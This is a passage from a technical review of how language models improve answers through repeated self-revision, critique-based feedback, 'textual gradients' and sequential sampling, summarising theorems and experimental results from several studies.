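The prompt probably contributed to this convergence, because it included instructions to leave a sentence alone if it was already optimal and to avoid unnecessary paraphrasing. To check quality, the researchers had Gemini 3.5 Flash compare three versions of ten abstracts, and it chose the final version every time. This suggests that the revisions helped, but ten abstracts and one AI judge are limited evidence.

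Repeated revision can stall at a wrong answer. In *Closed-Loop Knowledge Dynamics* (Wu, Yu and Yin, 2026), a model revised its own fixes for two real software bugs over ten rounds, in five separate runs per bug. The code passed 14% of the hidden tests for one bug and 40% for the other, and further revision did not raise either figure. Generic feedback changed the code substantially without making it pass more tests. For the second bug, feedback that identified the root cause led to a complete fix in all five runs, while feedback that only reported the error worked in only some runs.

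Wu, Yu and Yin chose these two bugs partly because the feedback had an informative effect, so the results show what can happen but not how often. They also offer a simple model of convergence. If each round multiplies the distance to some stable text by a factor below 1 and adds a little random variation, the upper bound on the size of the edits shrinks exponentially to a floor. This matches the pattern in the abstracts, and the mathematics closely resembles the accuracy recursion. But the distance in this model is to a stable text, which need not be good.

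Text can also keep changing while its quality stays the same. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models repeatedly rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Each model could test a new version and then adopt it or declare that it had finished. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared themselves finished in all 18 of their runs, but GPT-4o did so in only one of nine. Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run to 101 versions, and the model still did not stop.

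To test whether the changes were improvements, he generated new answers under the old and new prompts and had the same model judge them blind, in both orders. He counted a verdict only if it was the same in both orders.

| Model | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
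| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

About 30% of the distinct words in GPT-4o's prompt were new in each version, yet the judge never found a reliable difference in the answers. GPT-5.1 more often made its prompt worse, mainly because longer instructions made its answers wordier and less concrete. Most of the two Claude models' successes came from their first change. Of their six later changes, two helped, two hurt and two made no detectable difference. Even the first change was not reliably useful, since a first self-written prompt beat having no prompt in only nine of 16 comparisons across the five models.

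## Where does the improvement in a revised answer come from?

The accuracy recursion in the previous section uses the rate at which revision fixes wrong answers without explaining it. That rate is hardest to explain when a model revises unaided, because its only input is the original prompt and its own writing. The data processing inequality implies that processing this text cannot add information about the world.

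A model's first answer may not use all the information the model has. Someone who multiplies 47 by 68 in their head may get it wrong, then get it right on paper without learning any new facts. Likewise, when a model improves its answer without outside help, the improvement must come from better use of what the prompt and the model's weights already contain.

### Information, judgement and computation

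Outside feedback is the simplest source of improvement, because it can add information the model lacked. If the gain comes from feedback, it should depend on what the feedback contains and disappear when there is none. *RefineBench* reports a large difference between guided and unguided revision, which fits this prediction.

A model may also be better at judging answers than at writing them. In that case, unaided revision should help on tasks where checking an answer is easier than producing one, and fail where both are equally hard. Revision should also preserve correct answers more reliably than a fresh attempt would.

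Finally, a second pass adds computation. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, so writing more tokens lets it carry out more steps. If this explains the improvement, a longer first attempt should help as much as a revision, and models that already reason at length before answering should gain less from revision.

These sources can act together. To separate judgement from computation, an experiment has to compare revision with a fresh attempt of the same length.

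### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, offer a theory of how a model can improve through its own judgement. They define sharpening as any process that shifts a model's probability towards answers with a high self-reward, a score that comes from the model alone. The self-reward could be the model's own grade for an answer, but their theorems use the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the answer.

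A model can struggle to write the answer it rates as most likely. Computing the probability of a given answer is easy, but finding the most likely answer means searching an enormous number of possibilities. In the worst case the problem is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method. In the previous section's example with first tokens A and B, greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step, starts with B and ends with an answer that has a probability of 20%, even though an answer starting with A has a probability of 40%. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that greedy decoding always finds the most likely answer if that answer has a probability above one half.

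They call a model (ε, δ)-sharpened if, on at least a share 1 − ε of prompts, it gives the base model's likeliest answer a probability of at least 1 − δ. How hard this is to achieve depends on coverage:

C_cov = average over prompts of 1 / (base model's probability for its likeliest answer)

C_cov is the coverage coefficient from the regret bounds, averaged over prompts, for a comparator that always gives the most likely answer. If that answer has a 5% probability on every prompt, C_cov is 20.

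Their main algorithm draws n answers to each of P training prompts, keeps the likeliest, and trains the model to produce the kept answers directly. It is best-of-n with the model as its own reward model, followed by training that makes the repeated draws unnecessary. If n = s × ln(2/δ), the share of prompts on which the new model falls short is, up to a constant, at most

ln(|Π|/ρ) / (δ × P) + C_cov / s

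Here |Π| is the number of models that training can choose from, and ρ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The first term is the usual error from learning with limited examples. The second covers prompts on which the most likely answer is still too rare to find. The reciprocal of that answer's probability averages C_cov over prompts, so it exceeds s on at most a fraction C_cov/s of them. On the other prompts, all n draws miss the most likely answer with probability at most e^(−n/s), which equals δ/2.

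For a fixed δ, no algorithm that draws the same number of answers to every prompt can guarantee the same result with far fewer draws. A variant that adapts the number of draws to each prompt can use fewer, because its total grows in proportion to 1/ε instead of 1/ε². However, the guarantee for the main algorithm assumes that one of the available models reproduces the best-of-n distribution exactly. Coverage can also be very poor for long answers. If the most likely answer has 200 tokens, each with a typical probability of 95%, its total probability is only about one in 28,500. Huang, Block and colleagues therefore also prove versions of their results that accept answers close to the most likely one.

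The theorem guarantees more likely answers, but these are not necessarily better. To test whether they are, the researchers drew 50 answers per question from seven small or older models on six sets of mathematics, logic and science questions. Choosing the most likely answer beat a single random draw for every model on every task. Results against greedy decoding were mixed, although every model improved on at least one task. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct did worse on school word problems because its most likely answers were short and skipped the reasoning. Choosing by log-probability divided by answer length, or by majority vote, generally gave larger gains.

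Training on the most likely answers also raised the accuracy of Phi-3.5-Mini, by 19% on harder mathematics problems, 12% on logic questions and 2% on word problems, relative to the original model's greedy answers. These figures come from the best checkpoint in each training run, so they may be somewhat too high.

These experiments select among independent answers, but revision can also sharpen the distribution of answers. If the score is the answer's log-probability, the KL-regularised optimum is proportional to p(y)^(1 + 1/τ). Karan and Du's method approaches this kind of distribution by repeatedly rewriting part of an answer. For revision based on written critiques, as in *Self-Refine*, nobody has shown that each revision increases the self-reward.

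### Measuring the gap between generation and verification

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measure how much a model's own judgement could improve its answers. Their generation-verification gap is the average quality of the answers after filtering or reweighting them by the verifier's scores, minus the average quality before.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, and its check accepts 90% of the correct answers and 45% of the wrong ones. The accepted answers are then correct 0.54/(0.54 + 0.18) = 75% of the time, so the gap is 15 points. Dividing this by the 40 points of possible improvement gives a relative gap of 37.5%. The gap is positive whenever the check accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones.

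Song and colleagues drew 128 answers per question from several families of pretrained models and had a model check each answer once. On mathematics problems, almost no form of checking helped the smallest models. With one method, where the model reasoned before giving a score, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute. When one model wrote the answers and another checked them, the gap was larger for more capable checkers and smaller for more capable writers, whose errors were harder to spot.

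Song and colleagues also found tasks where the gap nearly vanished. Qwen-2 models answered up to 41% of factual questions correctly, but checking raised their accuracy by less than one percentage point. They suggest that a model that never learned a fact can neither state nor recognise it. Small Sudoku puzzles are easier to check than to solve, yet only the largest models gained from checking. It raised the accuracy of Qwen-2 72B from 9% to 26%, while the smaller Qwen-2 models stayed almost the same. A task that is easy to check in principle can therefore still be too hard for a particular model to check.

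They also repeatedly retrained models on answers that passed the models' own checks, and the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The chance that at least one of many draws was correct also fell, possibly because the models rejected rare correct answers. Although this was retraining rather than revision within a prompt, it suggests that self-judgement can quickly stop providing useful signal.

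In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts and tested them throughout training. The models could verify a fact before they could state it, and later training on other material weakened their ability to verify facts less than their ability to state them. When the researchers replaced a fact with a new version, the models stated the new version but often accepted both as true.

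The gap also appeared in much newer models. When asked for basketball scores from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, but when asked to check a given score, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. More reasoning did not noticeably improve its ability to recall or check scores, so extra computation seems to help little when the task is to recall a fact.

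The two studies' results are compatible because Song and colleagues tested models on their own answers, while Davidson and colleagues mostly supplied the answers to check. A model may be worse at rejecting its own errors. If GPT 5.4 judged its own scores as accurately as the supplied ones, 87% of those it accepted would be right. The study did not test this, and rejecting a wrong score would improve the final answer only if another attempt produced the right one.

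### Can models correct their reasoning unaided?

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and that their answers sometimes got worse when they tried. Later critics pointed out that some earlier successes had relied on knowing which answers were wrong. In the *Self-Refine* mathematics test, for example, an outside source identified the errors.

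Newer models do better on some tasks. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had five models answer questions and then revise their answers without outside help. The table shows accuracy on SAT puzzles, which ask for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, and on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge and reasoning.

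| Model | SAT, first answer | SAT, revised | Exam, first answer | Exam, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% | 9.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 11.0% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% | 13.5% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% | 16.5% | 23.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0% | 100% | 34.2% | 35.4% |

(For Gemini Pro, the SAT results come from version 3 and the exam results from version 2.5.)

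All five gains on SAT were statistically significant, but on the exam only DeepSeek's and Gemini Flash Lite's were. This fits the idea that revision helps when answers are easy to check. On another reasoning benchmark, gains were also larger in the parts whose answers AI judges rated easier to verify (correlation 0.65).

The changes to individual answers suggest that revision works differently on the two tasks. On SAT, Claude Haiku 4.5 kept all of its correct answers and fixed 74% of its wrong ones, which would be surprising if it had just tried again. On the exam, it kept 23% of its correct answers and fixed 12% of its wrong ones. This looks much more like answering from scratch, although few of its first answers were correct.

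Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with a fresh attempt of equal length, so they don't know how much of the gain comes from extra computation. Gemini Pro improved only slightly on the exam, despite having plenty of room to improve. This fits the idea that extra computation causes the gain, because Gemini Pro already reasons before answering. But longer reasoning doesn't always help. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) gave small models the correct answer and asked them to improve their reasoning. Beyond some point, longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy. Harder problems may also lead to longer reasoning, so this correlation does not show that the extra length caused the errors.

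*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark of correction methods, also reports gains both with and without outside resources, though the gains were more stable with them. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes two methods for training models to correct themselves. SCoRe uses reinforcement learning over several turns, and S²R trains models to check answers as well as correct them. Such training can build outside information about correct answers into the weights, even if the model receives none when it later revises alone.

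The 2023 finding is therefore out of date as a general claim about what models can do. It is still a reason for caution on many tasks, since unaided revision barely changed average scores in *RefineBench*.

### Critiques as ranked examples

An accurate critique improves a revised answer only if the model can use it when revising. *A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows one way a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, could do this without changing its weights. The paper treats each earlier answer and its critique as a training example within the prompt, consisting of the question, the answer and a score.

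In one simplified task, an answer is a list of numbers, and the correct answer is a linear function of the question. The prompt contains flawed answers with scores but never the correct answer, so the transformer has to use the ranking of the answers to improve its current guess.

One way to do this is gradient descent, which repeatedly changes a guess in the direction that most reduces some loss. The loss here comes from the Bradley-Terry formula, with an answer's score equal to minus its squared distance from the guess. For two answers, a gradient step simplifies to

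change in guess = 2η × b × (better answer − worse answer)

where η is the step size and b is the probability that the formula gives to the wrong ranking. Suppose the guess is 0, the better answer is 1 and the worse one is −1. Both are equally far from the guess, so b is 0.5, and a step with η = 0.25 moves the guess to 0.5. If a wrong critique swaps the scores, the guess moves to −0.5 instead. Even with correct critiques, enough steps would carry the guess past 1, because a ranking of two answers gives a direction but no stopping point.

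Wang, Wu and colleagues prove that a transformer layer with suitable weights performs exactly this step. The layer needs two attention heads, each of which takes a weighted average of information from different positions in the prompt. One head picks out the answer with the highest score, and the other averages the answers according to their distance from the guess. The construction uses softmax attention, the standard kind, because it can put almost all of its weight on the highest score, which is difficult with simpler linear attention.

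The construction ranks N answers by stacking N − 1 blocks, each with three attention heads. Each block handles the best remaining answer. A feed-forward network, which processes each position separately, then masks that answer so that the next block handles the next-best one.

The researchers trained small transformers on this artificial task with 20 examples per prompt. Errors fell as the transformers saw more examples and rose when random numbers replaced some of the scores. The transformers failed when they had no feed-forward networks or used linear attention, and using more than three heads helped little. Adding layers beyond 15 also helped little, although the construction would use 19 blocks. The trained networks may therefore use a related method rather than the exact construction.

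Tests on real language models examined only their behaviour. On questions designed to reveal social bias, more accurate critiques led to better revised answers from Vicuna-7b. When the model used its own critiques, its performance declined after about one round, while correct critiques helped for up to three. A model with 1.8 billion parameters could not improve even with correct critiques, so using feedback appears to be a separate ability from producing it. These results fit the gradient account, but they also fit any other account in which models use accurate feedback.

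### Learning which approach works

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* that one larger transformer can combine K expert transformers, each suited to a different task, and use scores from an outside verifier to choose among them. It chooses an expert, writes an answer using that expert's method, receives a score, and uses the scores so far to choose again. It switches off the other experts by directing their attention to a position that contributes nothing to the answer.

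After T attempts, the expected shortfall from the highest possible score is at most λ + reg(T), where λ is the best expert's shortfall and reg(T) is the loss from not yet having identified that expert. With a suitable selection method, reg(T) shrinks towards zero. Independent draws cannot improve in this way, because each has the same distribution as the first. However, the network's width must grow in proportion to K, and the proof covers only transformers without feed-forward networks and requires an unusual encoding of token positions.

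In the accompanying experiment, small transformers had to copy a string if a logic puzzle had a solution and reverse it otherwise. Accuracy stopped at 63% without feedback, but the larger models were nearly perfect when they received feedback from a verifier. This is a limited test of self-correction because there were only two plausible answers. Once the verifier rejected one, the model could give the other without solving the puzzle.

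### From possible to actual mechanisms

Both constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but not that ordinary training finds them, because many different internal procedures can produce the same improvement. The small transformers of Wang, Wu and colleagues are somewhat stronger evidence, since they learned their weights from data. However, the transformers were trained directly on ranked examples, whereas a language model learns mainly by predicting text.

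To test the gradient account in a language model, researchers would need to find attention heads that pick out the best-rated answer, then check whether disabling those heads removes the benefit of critiques. They would also need to check whether the model's internal representation of the answer moves in the direction the ranking loss predicts.

*On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) offers some evidence from inside trained models, though for a different mechanism. It reports that instructions to self-correct activate certain concepts in the model, and that as these concepts settle over repeated rounds, the model's uncertainty falls and its performance stabilises. We would expect sharpening to reduce uncertainty, but a model can also become more certain of a wrong answer. The finding also doesn't show whether any layer compares earlier answers or performs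 a gradient step.

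## Does written feedback work like a gradient?

Papers on several refinement methods describe written feedback as a gradient, after the quantity that guides neural network training. If this were accurate, the mathematics of gradient descent, including its convergence proofs, would apply to refinement.

### Test-Time Preference Optimization

Test-Time Preference Optimization (TPO), a method from Li and colleagues, uses a reward model to guide revision.

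1. Draw five answers from the base model, score them and store them.
2. Take the stored answers with the highest and lowest scores, and ask the language model to explain why the best one is better. This explanation is the "textual loss".
3. Ask the model to turn the explanation into instructions for improving the best answer. These are the "textual gradient".
4. Ask the model to follow the instructions, and draw five new answers.
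5. Score and store the new answers. After the first round, go back to step 2.
6. After the second round, return the highest-scoring of all 15 stored answers.

One of the paper's examples is the question "How do you get water in the desert?" The best initial answer described five methods, and the worst mentioned two in a single sentence. The model criticised the short answer as oversimplified, then suggested adding real examples, the limitations of each method, practical tips and sources. It followed only some of these suggestions. The revised answer included new examples, such as fog harvesting in the Atacama Desert, and tips for saving water, but it cited no sources and added no new limitations.

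Li and colleagues tested TPO on three models from 2024. Llama-3.1-70B-SFT had not been trained on human preferences, but the other two had. The table shows each model's results without and with TPO. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure win rates on open-ended requests, and MATH-500 measures accuracy on mathematics problems.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | MATH-500 |
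|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-SFT | 16.8 → 40.5 | 27.8 → 33.0 | 44.1 → 69.7 | 61.8 → 71.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 34.9 → 48.5 | 36.9 → 39.1 | 59.0 → 69.5 | 66.4 → 71.6 |
| Mistral-Small (22B) | 38.5 → 60.5 | 45.7 → 53.4 | 53.8 → 72.2 | 57.6 → 62.2 |

Every figure improved, but the raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2 rose much more than the length-adjusted ones. Much of the raw gain may therefore come from longer answers, as we would expect if the model's feedback on its own answers is repeatedly to add examples and tips. TPO also improved results on two safety benchmarks and a set of general dialogue prompts, but two of these three tests were scored by a reward model that TPO also used for selection.

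The table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from revision, because picking the best of 15 independent answers would probably also raise most of these figures. A more informative test compared TPO with best-of-n on 100 randomly chosen prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. TPO's answers beat best-of-30 answers 65.2% of the time and best-of-60 answers 57.5% of the time. With so few prompts, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the advantage over best-of-60 could be due to chance.

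Li and colleagues also tested whether the contrast between good and bad answers matters, by having the model revise the best answer without seeing a worse one. For the model without preference training, the scores of new answers still rose, but from the second round on they rose less than with TPO. This version helped the models with preference training only a little. TPO itself failed with a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose new answers scored lower from round to round. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model's weaker ability to follow instructions.

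*Textual Self-Attention Network* (Mo, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), a successor to TPO, borrows from the attention mechanism of transformers. A model compares several high-scoring answers in writing and then combines their strengths into a new one. After five rounds on Llama-3.1-70B-SFT, the method scored 8.5 on a newer version of Arena-Hard, compared with 6.0 for TPO, but 28.2 on MATH-500, compared with 32.0 for TPO. (These scores are lower than those in the table partly because the researchers compressed the model.) The method also improved the small Llama model on which TPO had failed. It uses no numerical attention weights, so "attention" is as much an analogy here as "gradient" is in TPO.

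### Where the analogy comes from

TPO takes its prompts for steps 3 and 4 from TextGrad, a software framework for improving text with written feedback. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024) modelled TextGrad on neural network training. A network's loss, a number that measures its error, depends on all of its many layers. Backpropagation works backwards from the loss to calculate how a small change in each layer would affect the loss.

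TextGrad imitates this in words. Suppose a model answers a question under a system prompt, and a second model evaluates the answer. TextGrad first has a model suggest how to change the answer to get a better evaluation. It then gives the model this criticism and has it suggest how to change the system prompt to improve the answer. Finally, the model writes a new system prompt based on this advice.

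The same software can revise a single answer, which requires only one link of the chain. On GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, three revisions raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 51% to 55%. But the final answer was a majority vote over all the versions, so voting may account for some of the gain.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues state that they use gradients as a metaphor. How far the metaphor holds still matters, because an explanation of refinement could use the theory of gradient descent only if written feedback had the properties that the theory requires.

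### What a convergence proof needs

Gradient descent repeatedly moves a list of numbers x against the gradient g of a loss f:

new x = x − η × g

where η is the step size. The gradient points in the direction in which f rises fastest, so the step goes downhill. The proof also assumes that f is smooth, meaning that the gradient changes by at most K times the distance moved. Each step then satisfies

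f(new x) ≤ f(x) − η × (1 − Kη/2) × (length of g)²

The loss therefore falls at every step if η is below 2/K, unless the gradient is already zero. Since the loss cannot fall below its minimum, the gradient must shrink towards zero, so the process approaches a flat point, though not necessarily the best one.

For example, if f(x) = x², the gradient is 2x and K is 2. Starting from x = 3, a step size of 0.25 gives 1.5, then 0.75, and so on towards the minimum at 0. A step size of 1.1 is too large. It gives −3.6, then 4.32, and the loss grows without limit even though the gradient is exact.

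We can now check whether written feedback supplies each part of the proof.

TPO has a numerical objective, the reward model's score. But the model that writes the critique is given only the two answers, not their scores, so it has to infer why one scored higher. If the real reason was length, the critique may give a different one. When a model criticises its own answer without a reward model, as in *Self-Refine*, there may be no numerical objective.

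Written feedback is also not guaranteed to point toward a lower loss, because a critique is an opinion about what would help, whereas a gradient is calculated from the loss itself. Lee, Boen and Finn (2025), who designed a similar method, write in *Feedback Descent* that textual feedback is "not a literal gradient" and is sometimes contradictory. The small Llama model's falling scores show that following feedback can make results worse.

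Written feedback also has no step size. We can ask a model for a minor edit, but we cannot keep halving an edit until it is small enough to be safe. Quality does not vary smoothly with the text, since a small edit, such as inserting "not" into a sentence or changing one digit in a calculation, can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

Backpropagation is exact because it uses the chain rule from calculus. If y changes three times as fast as x, and z changes twice as fast as y, then z changes six times as fast as x. In TextGrad, a model instead reads criticism of an answer and writes criticism of the prompt. Nothing in this procedure ensures that the new criticism follows from the old one with the same exactness.

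Written feedback therefore supplies at most one of the five parts, so the convergence proof does not apply to it. TPO's highest score never falls from round to round, but only because the method keeps its best answer. Lee and colleagues derive fast convergence for feedback-guided revision under idealised assumptions, but they present it as motivation, not as a guarantee for real text.

### A test with wrong labels

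Even without a proof, feedback might behave like a gradient in practice. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this idea, which they call the gradient hypothesis, in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*. They used feedback to improve prompts (the general instructions a model receives before each question) rather than to revise single answers.

The main experiment replaced the correct labels in the training data with wrong ones. In ordinary machine learning, a network trained on wrong labels learns to give wrong answers. If written feedback worked like a gradient, prompts written in response to wrong labels should lower accuracy on new questions.

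The experiments used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and three datasets: the hardest part of GPQA, logic puzzles about who is lying (Web of Lies), and arithmetic with invented operations (Multistep Arithmetic). Each run updated the prompt ten times, using three training questions per update. In the simple configurations, each new prompt replaced the old one. In the validated configurations, the model wrote three new prompts per update, and the best one replaced the old prompt only if it did better than the old prompt on separate questions. Each simple configuration had 30 runs, but each validated one had only five because validation takes a lot of compute.

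Wrong labels were not significantly worse than correct labels in any of the 12 comparisons, or in any of 12 more in which a model, rather than a fixed template, evaluated the answers.

The strength of this evidence depends on statistical power, the probability that a test detects a real effect. For a large effect of 0.8 standard deviations, the power was 0.79 with 30 runs but only 0.12 with five. If all four comparisons on a dataset had an effect of that size, the probability of detecting at least one would have been 0.96. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large loss, but it could easily have missed a small one. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the simple configurations.

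Another comparison tested the chain of feedback against asking for a new prompt in one step. The chain asks for criticism of the answer, then criticism of the prompt, then a new prompt. It did significantly better in only one case, the simple configuration on Web of Lies (p = 0.0037). On Multistep Arithmetic, the one-step version may have been better, but the difference was just short of statistical significance.

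Web of Lies was also the only dataset on which removing the labels caused a significant drop in performance. Having some label helped the model write a better prompt for these puzzles, but a wrong label was apparently about as useful as a correct one.

Melcer and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the feedback mostly leads to general advice, typically to reason step by step, to avoid giving up with "unknown", or to keep the answer short enough to fit the length limit. A model can arrive at such advice even when the label for a particular question is wrong.

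One of their best prompts for Web of Lies came from an evaluation error. The evaluating model judged that all three people in a puzzle told the truth, when it was impossible to determine whether one of them did. The resulting feedback led to a prompt containing the false statement that every puzzle has a definite solution. This prompt still raised accuracy, because the answering model had been answering "unknown" far too often.

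The researchers also extended training to 100 updates, or ten passes through the same 30 questions. Accuracy on the training questions was about the same after ten passes as after one, and the prompts did not fit the wrong labels either. By contrast, a network trained by gradient descent on so little data would usually start to memorise it.

Another possible reason wrong labels did little harm is that a capable model may notice and ignore them, which a gradient cannot do. This would also count against the gradient hypothesis, but it would mean the model relies on its own judgement of the answers as well as on general advice. The tests covered only one model and one implementation, and results varied a lot between runs, so other models may behave differently.

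### What follows for revising a single answer

These results do not carry over directly to TPO or *Self-Refine*, which give feedback on single answers rather than on a prompt. A prompt has to work for a whole dataset, so general advice can help even if it comes from a mistaken criticism. But if a critic wrongly rejects a correct answer, a model that complies will replace it with a wrong one. In Wang, Wu and colleagues' experiments on social bias, more accurate critiques led to better revised answers.

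We therefore expect wrong labels to do more harm in answer revision. To test this, we could swap the best and worst answers in step 2 of TPO, so that the model has to explain why the worse answer is better. If the new answers scored just as well, the contrast would be contributing little, and the gains would have to come from general advice or selection.

If the swap lowered the scores, that would show that the content of the feedback matters, but not that the feedback is a gradient. We would expect the same result from a model that simply followed instructions. The transformer constructions in the previous section are different because they perform real gradient steps on numbers inside the network.

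### The analogy as a guide to design

The analogy between written feedback and gradients can suggest useful designs even if it explains nothing. The strongest argument for textual gradients is that problems known from training neural networks also occur with written feedback, and that versions of the usual remedies help.

Ding, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Textual Gradients via Sampling-Based Momentum*, found that when every TextGrad update used all the training examples, accuracy on algebra problems peaked at 50 examples and then declined, apparently because the model struggled to extract useful advice from very long inputs. Small random batches, which are standard in training neural networks, made it possible to use all 350 examples and raised the best accuracy by more than one percentage point. But they also made progress erratic. In one run, the prompts from two different updates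 differed by more than 20 points in validation accuracy.

In gradient descent, momentum makes steps less erratic by adding a fraction of the earlier steps to each new one, so that random errors partly cancel. Ding and colleagues' version records earlier prompts, samples from them with a preference for those with high validation accuracy, and uses these to generate the next prompt. Across six benchmarks, this raised TextGrad's average accuracy from 73.0% to 74.6%.

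This method differs considerably from numerical momentum, though. It favours successful prompts over recent ones, much like a search that returns to its best candidates. It also raised the average accuracy of COPRO, which uses no textual gradients, by about one point, so the benefit does not depend on feedback being a gradient. Ding and colleagues write that the two kinds of learning have distinct mechanisms, and they saw no steady convergence.

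The analogy has also led researchers to look at what happens when feedback passes through several models. If each layer of a deep neural network halves the gradient, it is about a thousand times smaller after ten layers, and if each layer doubles it, it is about a thousand times larger. In *Textual Equilibrium Propagation for Deep Compound AI Systems*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in chains of language models that write and test code. They lengthened a chain of four models to as many as 20 and sent feedback from the last model back to the first.

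When each model passed on everything it had received and added its own comments, the messages grew from about 2,000 tokens to over 32,000. When the models summarised the feedback instead, specific corrections turned into generic suggestions such as "improve code quality". The share of models that improved their output after feedback fell from 36% in the shortest chain to 5% in the longest. With a method that gives each model feedback on its own output, the share fell only from 37% to 33%.

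Chen and colleagues describe the loss with a simple formula. If a message of B tokens carries at most κ × B bits of useful information, and each model that rewrites it preserves at most a fraction α, then after k rewrites

useful information ≤ κ × B × α^k

With α = 0.8, at most 41% of the information remains after four rewrites and about 1% after 20. The original message would have to be about 87 times as long to make up for 20 rewrites. The fixed fraction α is assumed, not measured. The data processing inequality alone would allow α to be 1, which means no loss.

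The formula also doesn't use gradients. It would apply equally to people passing a message along a line, so the weakening of feedback is not evidence that feedback is a gradient. The practical lesson is to keep chains short and feedback specific. TPO's chain is already short, with only two written messages between the scores and the new answers.

Specific feedback seems to matter for single answers too. When Chen and colleagues limited TextGrad's feedback to 100 tokens, accuracy on multi-step counting problems fell from 74.2% to 68.9%, below the 72.4% the model achieved without revision. On 200 GPQA questions, the limit lowered accuracy from 41.0% to 39.5%, a difference of only three questions.

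## Can revision find good answers with fewer samples than independent drawing?

Unlike independent drawing, revision puts earlier answers in the prompt, which changes the distribution of the next answer. Revision needs fewer draws to find a good answer if this change makes good answers more likely, but it may need more if the change mainly makes new answers resemble old ones. Yu, Di and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* that revision can need far fewer draws under certain assumptions, but experiments with real models have given mixed results.

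### Three ways to measure cost

More computation usually improves results, so a fair comparison has to give revision and independent drawing the same amount. Researchers can measure computation in answers, tokens or elapsed time, and the choice can change which method performs better.

Counting answers is the simplest way to compare the two methods, but it leaves out the calls that generate feedback. *Self-Refine* uses a separate feedback call before each revision, so 60 answers take 119 calls to the model, while 60 independent answers take 60.

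Counting tokens includes this extra work and the reading of earlier answers. If each answer has 1,500 tokens and every prompt contains all the previous ones, the model must read an extra 42,000 tokens to produce eight answers. But it may also write less. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, studied models that write out long reasoning before they answer. With up to eight answers in the sequence, Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning on programming problems fell below 2,000 tokens on average, much less than for independent answers. Revision may therefore get less computation than independent drawing when both produce the same number of answers.

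Independent drawing has the advantage in elapsed time, because the draws can run simultaneously while each revision has to wait for the one before. With enough hardware, 64 independent draws take only as long as the slowest of them.

### Pretraining data as a mixture of authors

Yu and colleagues treat the pretraining data as written by several kinds of author, who may differ in style or skill. Each training document contains a question and several answers, all by the same kind of author, but no scores or feedback.

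The theory assumes that the language model has learned this distribution perfectly. Earlier answers in the prompt then serve as evidence about who is writing:

P(next answer) = sum over kinds of author of P(kind, given the earlier answers) × P(next answer, given the kind)

Suppose 90% of authors are careless and answer a question correctly 1% of the time, while 10% are careful and answer it correctly 30% of the time. Given only the question, the model is right with probability 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.039, so independent drawing takes about 26 draws on average to find a correct answer. If the prompt made it certain that the author was careful, the average would fall to about three.

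The success rate in the formula is a weighted average, which cannot exceed its largest component, so no prompt can make the model succeed more often than its best kind of author. In this theory, revision concentrates ability that the base model already has. The possible saving depends on how rare the best authors are. If they make up 10% of the mixture, identifying them can reduce the number of draws by at most a factor of ten.

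### The separation between parallel and sequential sampling

The comparison uses a comparator that always gives the best answer. Let p be the base model's probability for that answer when the prompt contains only the question, and p_best its probability under the kind of author most likely to write it. To bring regret down to ε in every case, the two approaches need at least this many draws:

- independent drawing: (1 − ε) / p
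- any method that can put earlier answers in the prompt: (1 − ε) / p_best

With ε = 0.05, the bounds in the example are about 24 draws for independent drawing and three for the sequential method. The sequential bound is lower whenever the best authors write the best answer more often than the whole mixture does.

Best-of-n reaches the first bound up to a logarithmic factor, so no other method of independent drawing can do much better. The second bound does not show that any method can reach it. To do so, an algorithm would have to steer the model towards the best authors without knowing who they are.

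### Reward-filtered sequential sampling

Yu and colleagues steer the model by putting only high-scoring answers in the prompt.

1. Start with an empty list.
2. Draw an answer. If the list has fewer than m answers, the prompt contains only the question. Otherwise it also contains the list.
3. Score the answer, and add it to the list if the score reaches a threshold γ.
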